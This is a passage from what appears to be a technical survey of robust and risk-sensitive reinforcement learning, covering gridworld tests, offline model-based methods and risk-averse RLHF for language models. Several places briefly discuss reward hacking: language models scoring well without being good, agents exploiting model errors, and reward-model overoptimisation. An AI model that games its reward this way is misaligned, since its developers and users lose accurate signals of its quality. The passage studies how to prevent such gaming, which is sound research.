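Zhang and colleagues derived robust fitted-Z iteration from soft robust MDPs. It is both a robust and a risk-sensitive method, because a KL-penalised adversary and entropic risk at every step give the same values. It learns from a fixed set of transitions recorded under the nominal model, without estimating the transition probabilities. For each state and action, it fits the average of exp(−βV(s′)) to the data, then takes the logarithm to convert this average into a value. Zhang and colleagues point out that, unlike an earlier robust method for fixed datasets, it does not need to learn additional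 variables to describe the adversary.

Because of this simplification, the method offers no extra protection against a changed mass when its data come from a deterministic simulator. Such data contain no variation for entropic risk to penalise, so the method computes the same values as a risk-neutral agent. If noise makes the next state worth 12 or 8 with equal probability, the value at β = 0.5 is 9.1 instead of the average of 10, and the agent becomes cautious. It then avoids states that were dangerous in the noisy data, which helps in an altered simulator only if the change leads to the same states.

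### The lava lake that moves

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) designed an early test of novelty that removes this kind of help. An agent on a small grid has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. It receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step. The agent trains on a single layout and is tested with the bridge over the lava one cell higher or lower. Leike and colleagues deliberately did not train it on many layouts, because the test layout would then have been another example of a familiar kind.

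DeepMind (2017) trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. It reported that both generalised poorly, and described an agent that avoids the lava in training but runs straight into it after the lava has moved. The agents could see every cell, including the lava's new position. But the lava had never moved during training, so they could earn full reward there by memorising a route.

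Neither agent was risk-sensitive or robust, so the result is only a baseline for risk-sensitive and robust methods. Rainbow learned a distribution of returns, which a CVaR agent needs, but it chose actions by their mean return.

Leike and colleagues suggest two solutions. The agent can look where the lava is and react, or it can follow a risk-sensitive route that stays as far from the lava as possible. A risk measure alone would not produce the second solution, because moves always succeed in the training layout. Suppose the route beside the lava has a return of 40 there and a wider one has a return of 38. With no chance of slipping, the agent would choose the route beside the lava under any risk measure. If slips gave that route a 1% chance of ending in the lava with a return of −50, its mean would be 39.1, still above 38, but its CVaR at level 0.1 would be 31. An agent using CVaR would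 then take the wider route, as the vehicle did on Chow and colleagues' grid.

A robust agent also needs a suitable uncertainty set. If an L1 set lets the adversary send the agent into the lava from any cell with the same small probability, the wider route is more dangerous because it takes more steps. A Wasserstein set based on distance along the grid lets the adversary do this with higher probability from cells near the lava, so the agent can prefer the wider route even if it never slipped in training.

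*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on the lava task from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The models scored far below zero before training. During reinforcement learning, their reward rose steadily and their validation scores rose almost as fast. By Leike and colleagues' standard, this counts as robustness to novelty only if the validation layouts were absent from training. It is also evidence about learning to recognize the lava, since the result does not depend on a risk measure or an ambiguity set.

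### Recent comparisons

Some recent evaluations change the environment more systematically but test only ordinary agents. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests three standard algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, on a 30 by 30 grid and changes one of the grid's five components after 250 episodes. The agents keep training after the change, so the experiment measures how they adapt rather than how well caution protects them beforehand.

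*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares RARL with three successors and a new method, RACER. RACER penalises the adversary when the robot is in a risky physical state, such as having a low torso or poor balance. This discourages the adversary from attacking a robot that is about to fall, so the robot spends more time in states from which it can learn. RACER also penalises disagreement between the agent's two value estimates. It is a robust method, and despite the paper's title, it does not apply a risk measure to returns.

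After training, Wu and colleagues froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over five training runs.

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| MixedNE-LD (noisy updates) | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238 ± 180 |
| CAT (adversary strength follows a schedule) | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301 ± 21 |
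| QARL (adversary becomes more rational) | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest mean on every task, but with five runs each, it leads the next-best method by at most about 1.4 standard errors. The original RARL is second on two of the four tasks, so nine years of refinements have brought no clear improvement on this test. Ordinary training scored 261, 119, 275 and 498.5, but without an adversary, so we can't use those scores to measure how much robustness the adversarial methods add.

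A second test removed the adversary and averaged returns over altered masses, friction and other physical properties. Compared with QARL, a disagreement penalty of strength 0.01 raised the mean return on all four tasks, 0.001 lowered it on all four, and 0.0001 raised it again. This pattern looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the penalty.

The second test also bears on Pinto and colleagues' idea that forces can stand in for model errors. QARL's mean return on the cart-pole was 498 against the new adversary but 295 with altered physics, and its returns on the other three tasks were also lower with altered physics. A policy that withstands every force its adversary can find may still fail when the robot's body changes.

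## Experiments on learning from fixed datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state, without interacting with the environment. This suits fields such as healthcare and robotics, where exploration is expensive or dangerous. The fixed dataset also makes it possible to measure how novel a state or action is by how much it differs from the recorded ones.

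Standard algorithms often fail when they learn from a fixed dataset. They move the estimated value of a recorded action towards r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action that the current policy would take next. If the dataset doesn't contain a′ in that state, it has nothing to correct the estimate of that action's value. The policy then favours the actions with the most inflated estimates, and further updates spread the inflation. Sims, Lu and colleagues explain in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the estimated values often grow without limit while actual performance collapses. An agent that could interact with its environment would try the overrated actions and correct its estimates from the results.

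Model-based methods fit a model of the environment to the data and train a policy in it, but the policy may exploit the model's errors. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) addressed this with a robust algorithm, RAMBO. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022), by the same authors, proposed a risk-sensitive algorithm, 1R2R.

Both algorithms train seven neural networks to predict a normal distribution over the next state and reward, and keep the five that do best on 1,000 held-out transitions. The agent practises in simulated runs that start from a recorded state and last at most five steps, because prediction errors accumulate. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, then trains the policy and its value function on batches that are half recorded and half simulated data. The two algorithms differ in how they make the simulated data pessimistic.

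### RAMBO: the model as adversary

RAMBO aims for the best worst-case expected return over all models T with

E_D[TV(T̂(·|s,a), T(·|s,a))²] ≤ ξ,

where T̂ is the model fitted to the dataset D and TV is the total variation distance. Because the average covers only recorded states and actions, the adversary faces no limit anywhere else. It may let an untried action lead to a crash that the fitted model rules out. The adversary can also divide its allowance unevenly among the recorded pairs, so the set is not rectangular and the robust backup doesn't solve the problem.

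RAMBO instead approximates the game by training the networks, with parameters φ, to minimise

λV_φ − E_D[log T_φ(s′,r|s,a)],

where V_φ is the policy's value in the model. The logarithmic term keeps the predictions close to the recorded transitions, and the value term makes the model as bad for the policy as possible. With a small λ, the data dominate wherever there are data, and the value term dominates elsewhere. Training repeats three steps 2,000 times:

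1. Simulate runs of two or five steps from recorded states under the current policy, choosing one network at random for each run.
2. Update the policy and value function 1,000 times on recorded and simulated data.
3. Update the networks 1,000 times. If a simulated outcome has a higher value than the agent expected, make it less likely, and otherwise make it more likely, while still fitting the recorded transitions.

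RAMBO's pessimism builds up gradually. In a one-step test problem, it overestimated the value of actions outside the dataset after five rounds, but by round 50 it had corrected this and chose the best action in the dataset.

### 1R2R: risk over an ensemble

1R2R doesn't change the networks after their initial training. It changes which of their predictions the agent learns from:

1. Start from a recorded state and let the policy choose an action.
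2. Draw ten candidate next states from the five networks.
3. Rank the candidates by value and reweight them with a risk measure. Under CVaR at level 0.5, the five worst candidates each get probability 0.2 and the rest get 0.
4. Draw the next state from the reweighted candidates, add the transition to the simulated data, and continue for one or five steps.
5. Update the policy and value function on recorded and simulated data, and return to the first step.

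This is iterated risk applied to the average model. Like *RASR*, it redraws the model at every step. If the networks disagree about an unfamiliar action, the candidates vary more and the worst ones lower the value. Random variation in the environment has the same effect.

Rigter and colleagues derive the size of the penalty for a simplified case with normal distributions. If chance gives the next state's value a standard deviation of σ_A, and disagreement between the networks gives it one of σ_E, CVaR is below the mean by

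c √(σ_A² + σ_E²),

where c is 0.80 at level 0.5 and 0.20 at level 0.9. A disagreement of 4 lowers the score by 3.2 at level 0.5 if there is no noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the same disagreement lowers the score by only a further 0.6. An agent that treats both sources alike is therefore less deterred by novelty where the environment is noisy.

In another one-step example, an agent that maximised the mean chose an action outside the data. Among the recorded actions, 0.4 had the highest mean, but an agent that maximised CVaR at level 0.1 chose −0.35 because that action's outcomes varied less. Using CVaR kept the agent within the data but lowered its expected reward compared with choosing 0.4.

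### Results on deterministic tasks

The main benchmark, D4RL, contains recordings of the simulated half-cheetah, hopper and walker, with four datasets for each. The "random" dataset comes from a random policy and "medium" from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" contains everything recorded while training that partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" mixes mediocre and expert runs. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert.

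RAMBO averaged 68.9 over the 12 datasets. The next best methods were MOReL (64.4), which penalises actions on which an ensemble disagrees, and COMBO and CQL (about 64 each), which lower the values of unrecorded actions. Without adversarial updates, RAMBO's average fell to 57.9. On six tasks in which a simulated ant crosses a maze, RAMBO averaged only 11, compared with 20 for copying the recorded behaviour and 63 for the best method.

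However, Rigter and colleagues chose the best of three settings for each dataset by testing the policies in the real environment, which an offline agent can't do. One of these settings has λ = 0, which turns off the adversary, and it was the best on 4 of the 12 robot datasets. Those four datasets therefore give no evidence that the adversary helps, and nearly all of its benefit must come from the other eight. When they chose the settings from the training values alone, RAMBO averaged 65.5, still slightly above its competitors.

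The evaluation of 1R2R included two offline methods that learn the whole distribution of returns. ORAAC keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and CODAC lowers the returns it predicts for unrecorded actions. The table gives results for the hopper, with standard deviations over five training runs for 1R2R and its variants.

| Recorded data | 1R2R with CVaR | No risk aversion | Single network | RAMBO | CODAC |
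|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 80.2 ± 15.8 | 64.4 ± 18.5 | 58.1 ± 23.2 | 92.8 | 63.9 |
| Medium-replay | 92.9 ± 10.7 | 55.3 ± 14.4 | 85.0 ± 27.9 | 96.6 | 68.8 |
| Medium-expert | 81.6 ± 22.9 | 88.6 ± 13.4 | 45.8 ± 20.1 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

RAMBO scored higher than 1R2R on all three datasets, though 1R2R's results vary too much between runs for the difference to mean much. Of the three, only the replay data showed a clear drop in performance when risk aversion was removed. On random data, removing it made the values diverge for both the hopper and the walker.

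The single-network version of 1R2R is averse only to the noise that its one model predicts, and it diverged on random data for both robots. These simulators are deterministic, so the risk comes from the model's errors, and detecting those through disagreement requires more than one network.

### Results on stochastic tasks

Rigter and colleagues also built tasks in which chance matters. In one, the agent must convert 100 units of a currency before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuates. In another, it chooses doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varies. They tuned every method for static CVaR at level 0.1, although 1R2R trains with iterated risk.

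| Task and score | 1R2R with CVaR | No risk aversion | Single network | RAMBO | CODAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency, CVaR | 64.0 | 31.4 | 61.3 | 28.7 | 67.6 |
| Currency, mean | 78.8 | 99.7 | 80.1 | 99.6 | 74.0 |
| HIV, CVaR | 53.9 | 41.2 | 47.3 | 52.5 | 26.7 |
| HIV, mean | 73.5 | 56.7 | 64.3 | 73.3 | 59.9 |

As in the earlier gamble, waiting for a better exchange rate pays off on average but sometimes ends badly. RAMBO takes this gamble, as the robust agent did earlier, and scores almost the same as the agent with no risk aversion. 1R2R doubles the CVaR but lowers the mean return by 21%. A single network does nearly as well as five, which suggests that the main risk here comes from changes in the exchange rate rather than errors in the model.

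In the HIV task, 1R2R and RAMBO performed about equally well on both scores. The two variants of 1R2R had lower averages, but their results varied widely between training runs. Rigter and colleagues did not test a version of 1R2R that was averse only to disagreement between networks. RAMBO, the closest substitute, failed on the currency task and succeeded on the HIV task.

A third set of tasks adds random pushes, like gusts of wind, to the hopper and the walker. The table shows the published CVaR scores, averaged over both robots and two wind strengths. CQL and TD3+BC, which penalises departures from the recorded actions, both maximise the mean return.

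| Recorded data | 1R2R with CVaR | RAMBO | CODAC | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 31.2 | 25.5 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 35.5 |
| Medium-replay | 42.9 | 36.2 | 34.4 | 31.5 | 29.6 |
| Medium-expert | 36.6 | 25.6 | 36.5 | 58.9 | 58.5 |

Rigter and colleagues report that 1R2R performs best on the medium and medium-replay data, but the averages support this only for medium-replay. On the medium data, 1R2R came within 10% of the best score on three of the four datasets, but it scored only 19 on the walker in strong wind, where TD3+BC scored 48. With expert data, the worst runs of the two risk-neutral methods were much better than those of any risk-sensitive or robust method. When the recorded behaviour is already good, staying close to it may protect an agent more than planning around bad outcomes.

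Risk aversion did not lower the mean return in the wind tasks. Without it, training diverged on 3 of the 12 datasets. On the other nine, 1R2R averaged 75, compared with 56 for the version without risk aversion. The usual trade-off between mean and risk assumes that the agent's model is accurate. Here the mean-maximising agent was exploiting errors in its model, so caution could improve both mean return and risk.

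### Was risk aversion enough?

*One Risk to Rule Them All* claims that risk aversion alone is enough to keep the policy near the data, but one of its own tests suggests otherwise. For the walker in wind, Rigter and colleagues removed the recorded transitions from the training batches and kept the risk measure. Over six datasets, the average CVaR fell from 28.5 to 7.2 and the average mean return from 64 to 27. The version without risk aversion did use recorded transitions and still diverged on three datasets, so 1R2R seems to need both recorded transitions and risk aversion. The paper also infers that the policy stays near the data mainly from scores and stable training, which are indirect evidence.

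Sims and colleagues question whether model errors are the main problem. When they replaced the learned model with the true environment and changed nothing else, methods that penalise uncertainty failed on most of the tasks.

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the short simulated runs. Suppose runs last five steps and a ledge is at least five steps from every recorded state. The agent can reach the ledge only as a run ends, so it never acts from there and training never updates the ledge's value. If the network's initial estimate is 1,000, that estimate stays and raises the value of every state that leads to the ledge. They call such places "edge-of-reach" states. They calculate that model errors could explain the exploding values only if the simulated rewards were around 100 million, but the rewards stayed below 10.

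The argument also applies to 1R2R on deterministic tasks. If all five networks were exactly right, the ten candidate states would be identical and reweighting them would change nothing. Improving the model would therefore remove the agent's caution even though the agent would still need it. On this view, disagreement among the networks helps partly by accident, because states at the edge of reach also tend to be unfamiliar to them. Sims and colleagues propose making the value function itself pessimistic, which still works when the model is perfect.

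### Uncertainty about values

An agent can also train several value functions and measure how much they disagree about long-run values. It then chooses actions by the mean of their estimates minus a multiple of the standard deviation. This estimates epistemic variance in the values used to choose actions, which is more relevant than disagreement about the next state because two models may disagree about the next state but agree about its value, or make small errors that add up over many steps.

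Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, identify a common flaw in how such ensembles learn, which is that many algorithms train every member on the same pessimistic target. Suppose each of nine steps adds an independent disagreement between members, with a standard deviation of 1. With a shared target, the agent subtracts 1 at every step, for a total of 9. If each member learns from its own estimates, the values at the start have a standard deviation of √9 = 3, and the agent subtracts 3 once. This resembles the difference between iterated and static risk. Ghasemipour and colleagues' method, which gives each member a fully separate network and targets, outperformed well-tuned competitors by a wide margin on ant mazes, where RAMBO did poorly.

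*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises two other shortcuts, mixing the two kinds of uncertainty, as 1R2R does deliberately, and using the lowest value in an ensemble to represent the agent's ignorance. It also studies how the data collector's attitude to risk affects what an agent can learn from the dataset. For example, a careful driver's records contain few skids, so an agent trained on them knows least about the most dangerous states.

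Methods that learn the whole distribution of returns have had mixed results offline. CODAC had the best CVaR on the currency task but did badly on the HIV task, and ORAAC did poorly on almost every task. Rigter and colleagues suggest that an accurate return distribution is hard to learn from a fixed and very noisy dataset. Such a distribution describes the variation in the recorded outcomes, so both methods need a separate mechanism to discourage actions that are not in the dataset.

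### Later tests of RAMBO

Newer work has weakened the case for RAMBO. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) varied the adversary's weight λ on the half-cheetah's medium-expert data. Weights of 0, 0.0003 and 0.005 led to similar value estimates, while at 0.05 and 0.1 the estimates fell without limit. RAMBO's published setting is 0.0003, so the adversary hardly affected the agent's pessimism on this dataset. This is hard to reconcile with the 11-point average benefit in the original tests, unless that benefit came mostly from other datasets.

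Their own method, ROMI, looks for the worst state within a distance ξ of each recorded next state and trains the model to predict states of similarly low value. They derive this from a Wasserstein set, but the derivation holds only if the adversary can move each outcome by at most ξ. In the earlier three-state example, a Wasserstein radius of 0.4 lowered the value from 8 to 6, whereas a limit of 0.4 on each outcome would have left it at 8, because no other state lay that close. In practice, ROMI stayed stable for ξ from 0.01 to 10, and larger ξ gave lower estimates, so a designer can use ξ to adjust its caution.

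In their D4RL comparison, ROMI averaged 79.5 and RAMBO 67.0. On a second benchmark, NeoRL, ROMI averaged 52.5, RAMBO 42.5 and the much simpler CQL 51.8. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025) also reports better results than RAMBO on 12 tasks and describes RAMBO's training as unstable. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that another robust method performs better with added noise and slightly worse without it, a tradeoff one would expect from a robust objective.

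These results make RAMBO look weaker relative to other robust methods, but they don't settle how robust methods compare with risk-sensitive ones. Qiao and colleagues' benchmark tables don't include 1R2R, and 1R2R's advantage on the currency task came from an aversion to randomness that ROMI doesn't have.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

Methods such as 1R2R and MOReL assume that networks disagree where they are likely to be wrong. But networks with the same design and training data can extrapolate in the same way. Rigter and colleagues proposed RAMBO partly because they considered neural networks' uncertainty estimates unreliable. RAMBO's adversary can introduce a bad outcome that no network predicts, though it may do so only slowly when λ is as small as 0.0003.

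*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested whether models' uncertainty tracks their errors by training them on one dataset and comparing the two on data from other policies. More recent tests show that the relationship depends heavily on distance from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement ranks a model's errors, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy for the task but 0.027 when they were random, which is when the agent had more need of the information.

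An uncertainty estimate can rank predictions well by error and still understate how large the errors are. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) examined a released model of a four-legged robot in which disagreement among five networks reduces the reward. Over 100 simulated steps, the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, but only 4.6% of errors were within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated model.

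Singh found several causes. The networks share most of their structure, so their predictions can differ only in how they use the shared part's output. At each step the code also feeds all five networks their average prediction, so their differences don't accumulate the way the errors do. Letting each network continue from its own predictions raised the coverage to 33%. A designer can correct a constant underestimate by increasing the penalty, but not one that grows with the length of the run. Singh used data from one robot and one gait and trained no policies, so it is unknown how much this error would harm an agent's performance.

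Adding more networks does not reliably help. When Rigter and colleagues increased 1R2R's ensemble from 5 networks to 15, the average CVaR for the walker in wind fell from 28.5 to 23.6.

A more direct approach is to measure how close an action is to the data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, combining disagreement with such a measure ranked errors better than disagreement alone. In Qiao and colleagues' D4RL comparison, Count-MORL, which bases its caution on estimated visit counts, averaged 77.3, while MOPO, which relies on the model's uncertainty, averaged 64.1. But a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so an estimated count has to pool similar states, and this pooling can mislead an agent, as in the flooded highway example.

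## Experiments with language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers commonly fine-tune these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, they train the model on examples of good text. Then they ask people to compare pairs of responses, and fit a reward model, a second network whose scores predict these choices. With the usual reward model, a response that scores 2 points higher than another should win 88% of comparisons between them. Finally, they train the language model to write responses with high scores.

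The last step maximises the average of

G(x,y) = r(x,y) − κ ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward model's score. π is the model in training and π_ref is the model before this step. Averaged over responses, the second term is κ times the KL divergence between the two models. This penalty limits reward hacking, in which the language model finds responses that score well without being good.

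### Return, environment and ambiguity set

In MDP terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token and G is the return. Adding a token to a text can produce only one new text, so the transitions are deterministic. The only randomness comes from the choice of prompt and the model's sampling. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) points out that the reward is the uncertain quantity in this setting.

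Most robust methods for control tasks guard against errors in the transition probabilities. Pure text generation has no uncertain transition probabilities, so the ambiguity set must contain something else, such as several reward functions, mixtures of prompts or sets of human preferences.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) replaces the average return with CVaR. In each iteration, the model responds to a batch of prompts, and the algorithm updates the model using a share of the responses. The algorithm uses the whole batch at first, so that the model also learns from successes, and then steadily reduces the share to the fraction α with the lowest returns.

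The prompts in a batch differ, so this tail consists largely of difficult prompts. Suppose half of all prompts are friendly and always lead to a return of 2, while the other half are hostile and always lead to −3. CVaR at level 0.5 is −3, which is also the average return if every prompt becomes hostile. More generally, the dual form of CVaR implies that the objective protects against changes in the mix of prompts, as long as no prompt becomes more than 1/α times as common. It does not protect against prompts that are missing from the data or against errors in the reward model.

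Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write positive endings for film reviews and to continue other texts without toxic language. On the most negative review openings, the average score was −2.61 before fine-tuning, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. The last two scores come from three training runs each and differ by about two standard errors. The improvements on the two toxicity tasks were smaller, from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83, but varied much less between runs.

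The reward on ordinary prompts rose when risk aversion was made stronger. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the score over 5,000 test samples from 1.57 to 1.76. However, the model was less fluent after risk-averse training than after ordinary RLHF. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed set of texts, was 47.4, compared with 44.3 for RLHF. The method may work mainly as hard-example mining, which is how Pinto and colleagues explained some of the gains from their adversary.

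### One model for many risk levels

Chaudhary and colleagues' method needs a separate model for each risk level. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can change the level without retraining. The level enters through the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Where the original network multiplies a layer's input h by a matrix W, the new one computes

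Wh + 2 Σ m_k(α) B_k A_k h.

The five products B_k A_k are small learned corrections, and a small extra network turns α into weights m_k(α) that sum to 1. W stays fixed. The corrections add about 1% to the parameters of a 70-million-parameter model and 8% to its training time. Putting the corrections only in the last layer worked almost as well. Stating α in the prompt gave much weaker control.

During training, the algorithm draws α from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and samples 32 responses to each prompt. Another network predicts the threshold η in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The objective averages CVaR_α(G) over prompts, so the tail is computed separately for each prompt. For the friendly and hostile prompts above, the objective is −0.5 at every α, because the responses to each prompt never vary.

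The tests used film reviews, prompts from a toxicity dataset and harmful requests from the Safe-RLHF dataset. For each test prompt, Liu and colleagues sampled 64 responses and averaged the scores of the worst fraction α, using values of α that were not used in training. The table shows means over five training runs of the smallest model. Higher scores are better. The first two rows involve no fine-tuning, and the next two show risk-averse models trained at one fixed value of α.

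| Model | Safe-RLHF, α = 0.2 | Safe-RLHF, α = 0.8 | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 | Toxicity, α = 0.2 | Toxicity, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 | −0.460 | −0.400 |
| Original model, level stated in prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 | −0.390 | −0.280 |
| Trained at level 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Trained at level 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
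| Separate model for each tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 | −0.104 | −0.079 |
| Best of five fixed-level models | 8.48 | 9.16 | 0.66 | 0.89 | −0.105 | −0.082 |
| Interpolation between two fixed-level models | 7.20 | 8.54 | 0.58 | 0.82 | −0.138 | −0.093 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

The risk-conditioned model nearly matches separate models trained for each risk level. It also does better than interpolation, which averages the token scores of the two nearest fixed-level models. Interpolation has difficulty producing a response that has a low probability under both models. For example, suppose a strict model and a lax one each give a balanced answer a probability of 0.01 and put 0.98 on opposite extremes. Averaging their scores equally gives the balanced answer a probability of only about 0.05.

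The scores at level 0.8 come closest to the mean reward in this comparison. Training at level 0.1 instead of 0.8 lowers those scores by 0.07 on Safe-RLHF, 0.007 on toxicity and 0.12 on reviews. Even the drop on reviews is less than one standard error. Lax training lowers scores in the tail far more. On reviews, the model trained at level 0.9 scored 0.29 in the worst fifth of responses, below the original model's 0.52. Apart from the reviews, these results give little reason to choose a level that isn't strict.

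In theory, the CVaR level α should make no difference. Suppose the original model gives a good reply, with a score of 1, in 90% of cases and a toxic one, with a score of −1, in the other 10%. With κ = 1, the optimal policy under ordinary RLHF gives the toxic reply 1.5% of the time. Under this policy, G is 0.91 for both replies, because the KL term exactly offsets the difference in their scores. Since the return never varies, its CVaR equals its mean at every level. No other policy can have a higher CVaR, because CVaR never exceeds the mean and this policy already maximizes the mean. An ideal model would therefore still write toxic replies 1.5% of the time at α = 0.01. The same argument works for any set of responses.

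Yet the setting did change behaviour in practice. When Liu and colleagues raised it from 0.16 to 0.46, the Safe-RLHF score for the worst fifth of responses fell from 8.55 to 6.12. Such differences must come from the limits of the model or from training that stops short of the optimum, so they are hard to predict for a different model. A designer could avoid the problem by applying CVaR to the reward alone and subtracting the KL penalty afterwards. In the example, the optimal probability of a toxic reply at level 0.2 would then be about 5 in a million.

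The results for larger models add less support than they seem to. The five models trained at fixed levels have 60 scores in total across the three tasks. When the base model has 2.8 billion parameters instead of 70 million, every one of these scores is higher by exactly 0.05 on Safe-RLHF, 0.01 on reviews and 0.005 on toxicity. Liu and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model only on Safe-RLHF, where the 20 corresponding scores are all higher by 0.11 or 0.12. Scores from separate training runs with standard deviations of about 0.2 would almost never differ by a constant. Without an explanation, these figures are not independent confirmation, and they also raise some doubt about the baselines in the table.

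### The worst of several reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) addresses errors in the reward model. It trains several reward models and compares three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. It treats only the reward as uncertain, and considers only the scores that the ensemble's members give.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 4 and the other two give it −1. Its mean score is 3. If all ten models give a second response a score of 1, the first response ranks higher by mean score but lower by minimum score. With λ = 1, the variance rule gives the first response −1.44, which is lower than any of its ten scores.

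Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are special or approximate cases of the entropic risk of the reward, taken over the ensemble. The mean and the lowest score are its two limits, and the variance rule matches it exactly when rewards are normally distributed. In the example, the entropic risk that corresponds to λ = 1 is −0.20. They suggest setting the risk parameter to 1/κ, so the designer has one fewer number to choose. They concede that the risk parameter and κ control different things, and they report no experiments. With five reward models, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

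Taking the lowest score for each response separately makes the adversary rectangular, because it can choose a different reward model for each response. Suppose response A scores 4 under one reward model and 0 under another, and response B scores 0 under the first and 4 under the second. Alternating between A and B gives an average score of 2 whichever reward model is right. But taking the lowest score gives both responses a 0, which ranks them below a third response that scores 1 under both models.

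The evidence on the worst-case rule is mixed. According to Hahami and colleagues, the pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking in the 2023 experiments. They also cite a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, in which using the lowest score could work less well than using the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar. Reward models can share mistakes, as the dynamics models did in control tasks. If all ten overrate an unfamiliar kind of response, the lowest score is also too high.

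*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises responses that look unlike the reward model's training data. The language model writes N responses, and the method subtracts the penalty from the scores of any unfamiliar ones before selecting the best. The reward estimate may vary by an amount that depends on the response. The penalty changes which response the user sees, but not the language model itself.

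### Shifts in prompts and annotators

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and κ ln(π/π_ref) serves as an implicit reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several models this way and uses the lowest of their implicit rewards, so here too only the reward varies.

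Other methods vary the data. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) minimises the worst loss over all data distributions within a given total variation distance of the original, to cope with a changed mix of prompts. An algorithm that trains on recorded comparisons can give the difficult ones more weight, but it still faces the support problem because it has no examples of the kinds of prompt that nobody recorded.

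*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses shifts in human preferences. It contrasts its approach with group methods, which keep a separate dataset for each group of people and optimise for the worst-case weighting of the groups. Those methods protect minorities already represented in the data but do not cover a new population whose preferences differ from those of every recorded group.

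*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows only the preference labels to vary and keeps prompts and responses fixed. It argues that developers control how they collect prompts and responses, and can reduce the uncertainty there with more data, but that disagreement and noise in human judgements remain. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer one response, and the true share could be anything from 60% to 80%. Under the usual loss, the robust choice is to predict 60%. If the range includes 50%, the robust model learns no preference from that comparison. The method is therefore cautious in that it keeps the model close to the original, which is safe only if the original model behaves safely.

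The newest of these methods, *TPO* (2026), lets the adversary vary the weights of different groups, the prompts within each group, and the preferences for each prompt and pair of responses all at once. The uncertainty set within each group is rectangular, so the adversary can first choose the worst preferences for every comparison and then the worst mix of prompts. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it also lets the adversary make every comparison misleading at the same time, as in a robust MDP where the worst case occurs at every step.

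### Rare failures and unfamiliar prompts

The risk-averse experiments are meant to prevent rare, severe failures, but they sample too few responses to be likely to include one. The strictest level Liu and colleagues use in training is 0.1, which corresponds to the worst tenth of responses, or seven out of 64. If a prompt leads to a disastrous response once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it among 64 responses is 0.6%. A better score for the worst tenth may therefore mean that ordinary bad responses became milder while the disastrous one stayed as likely as before.

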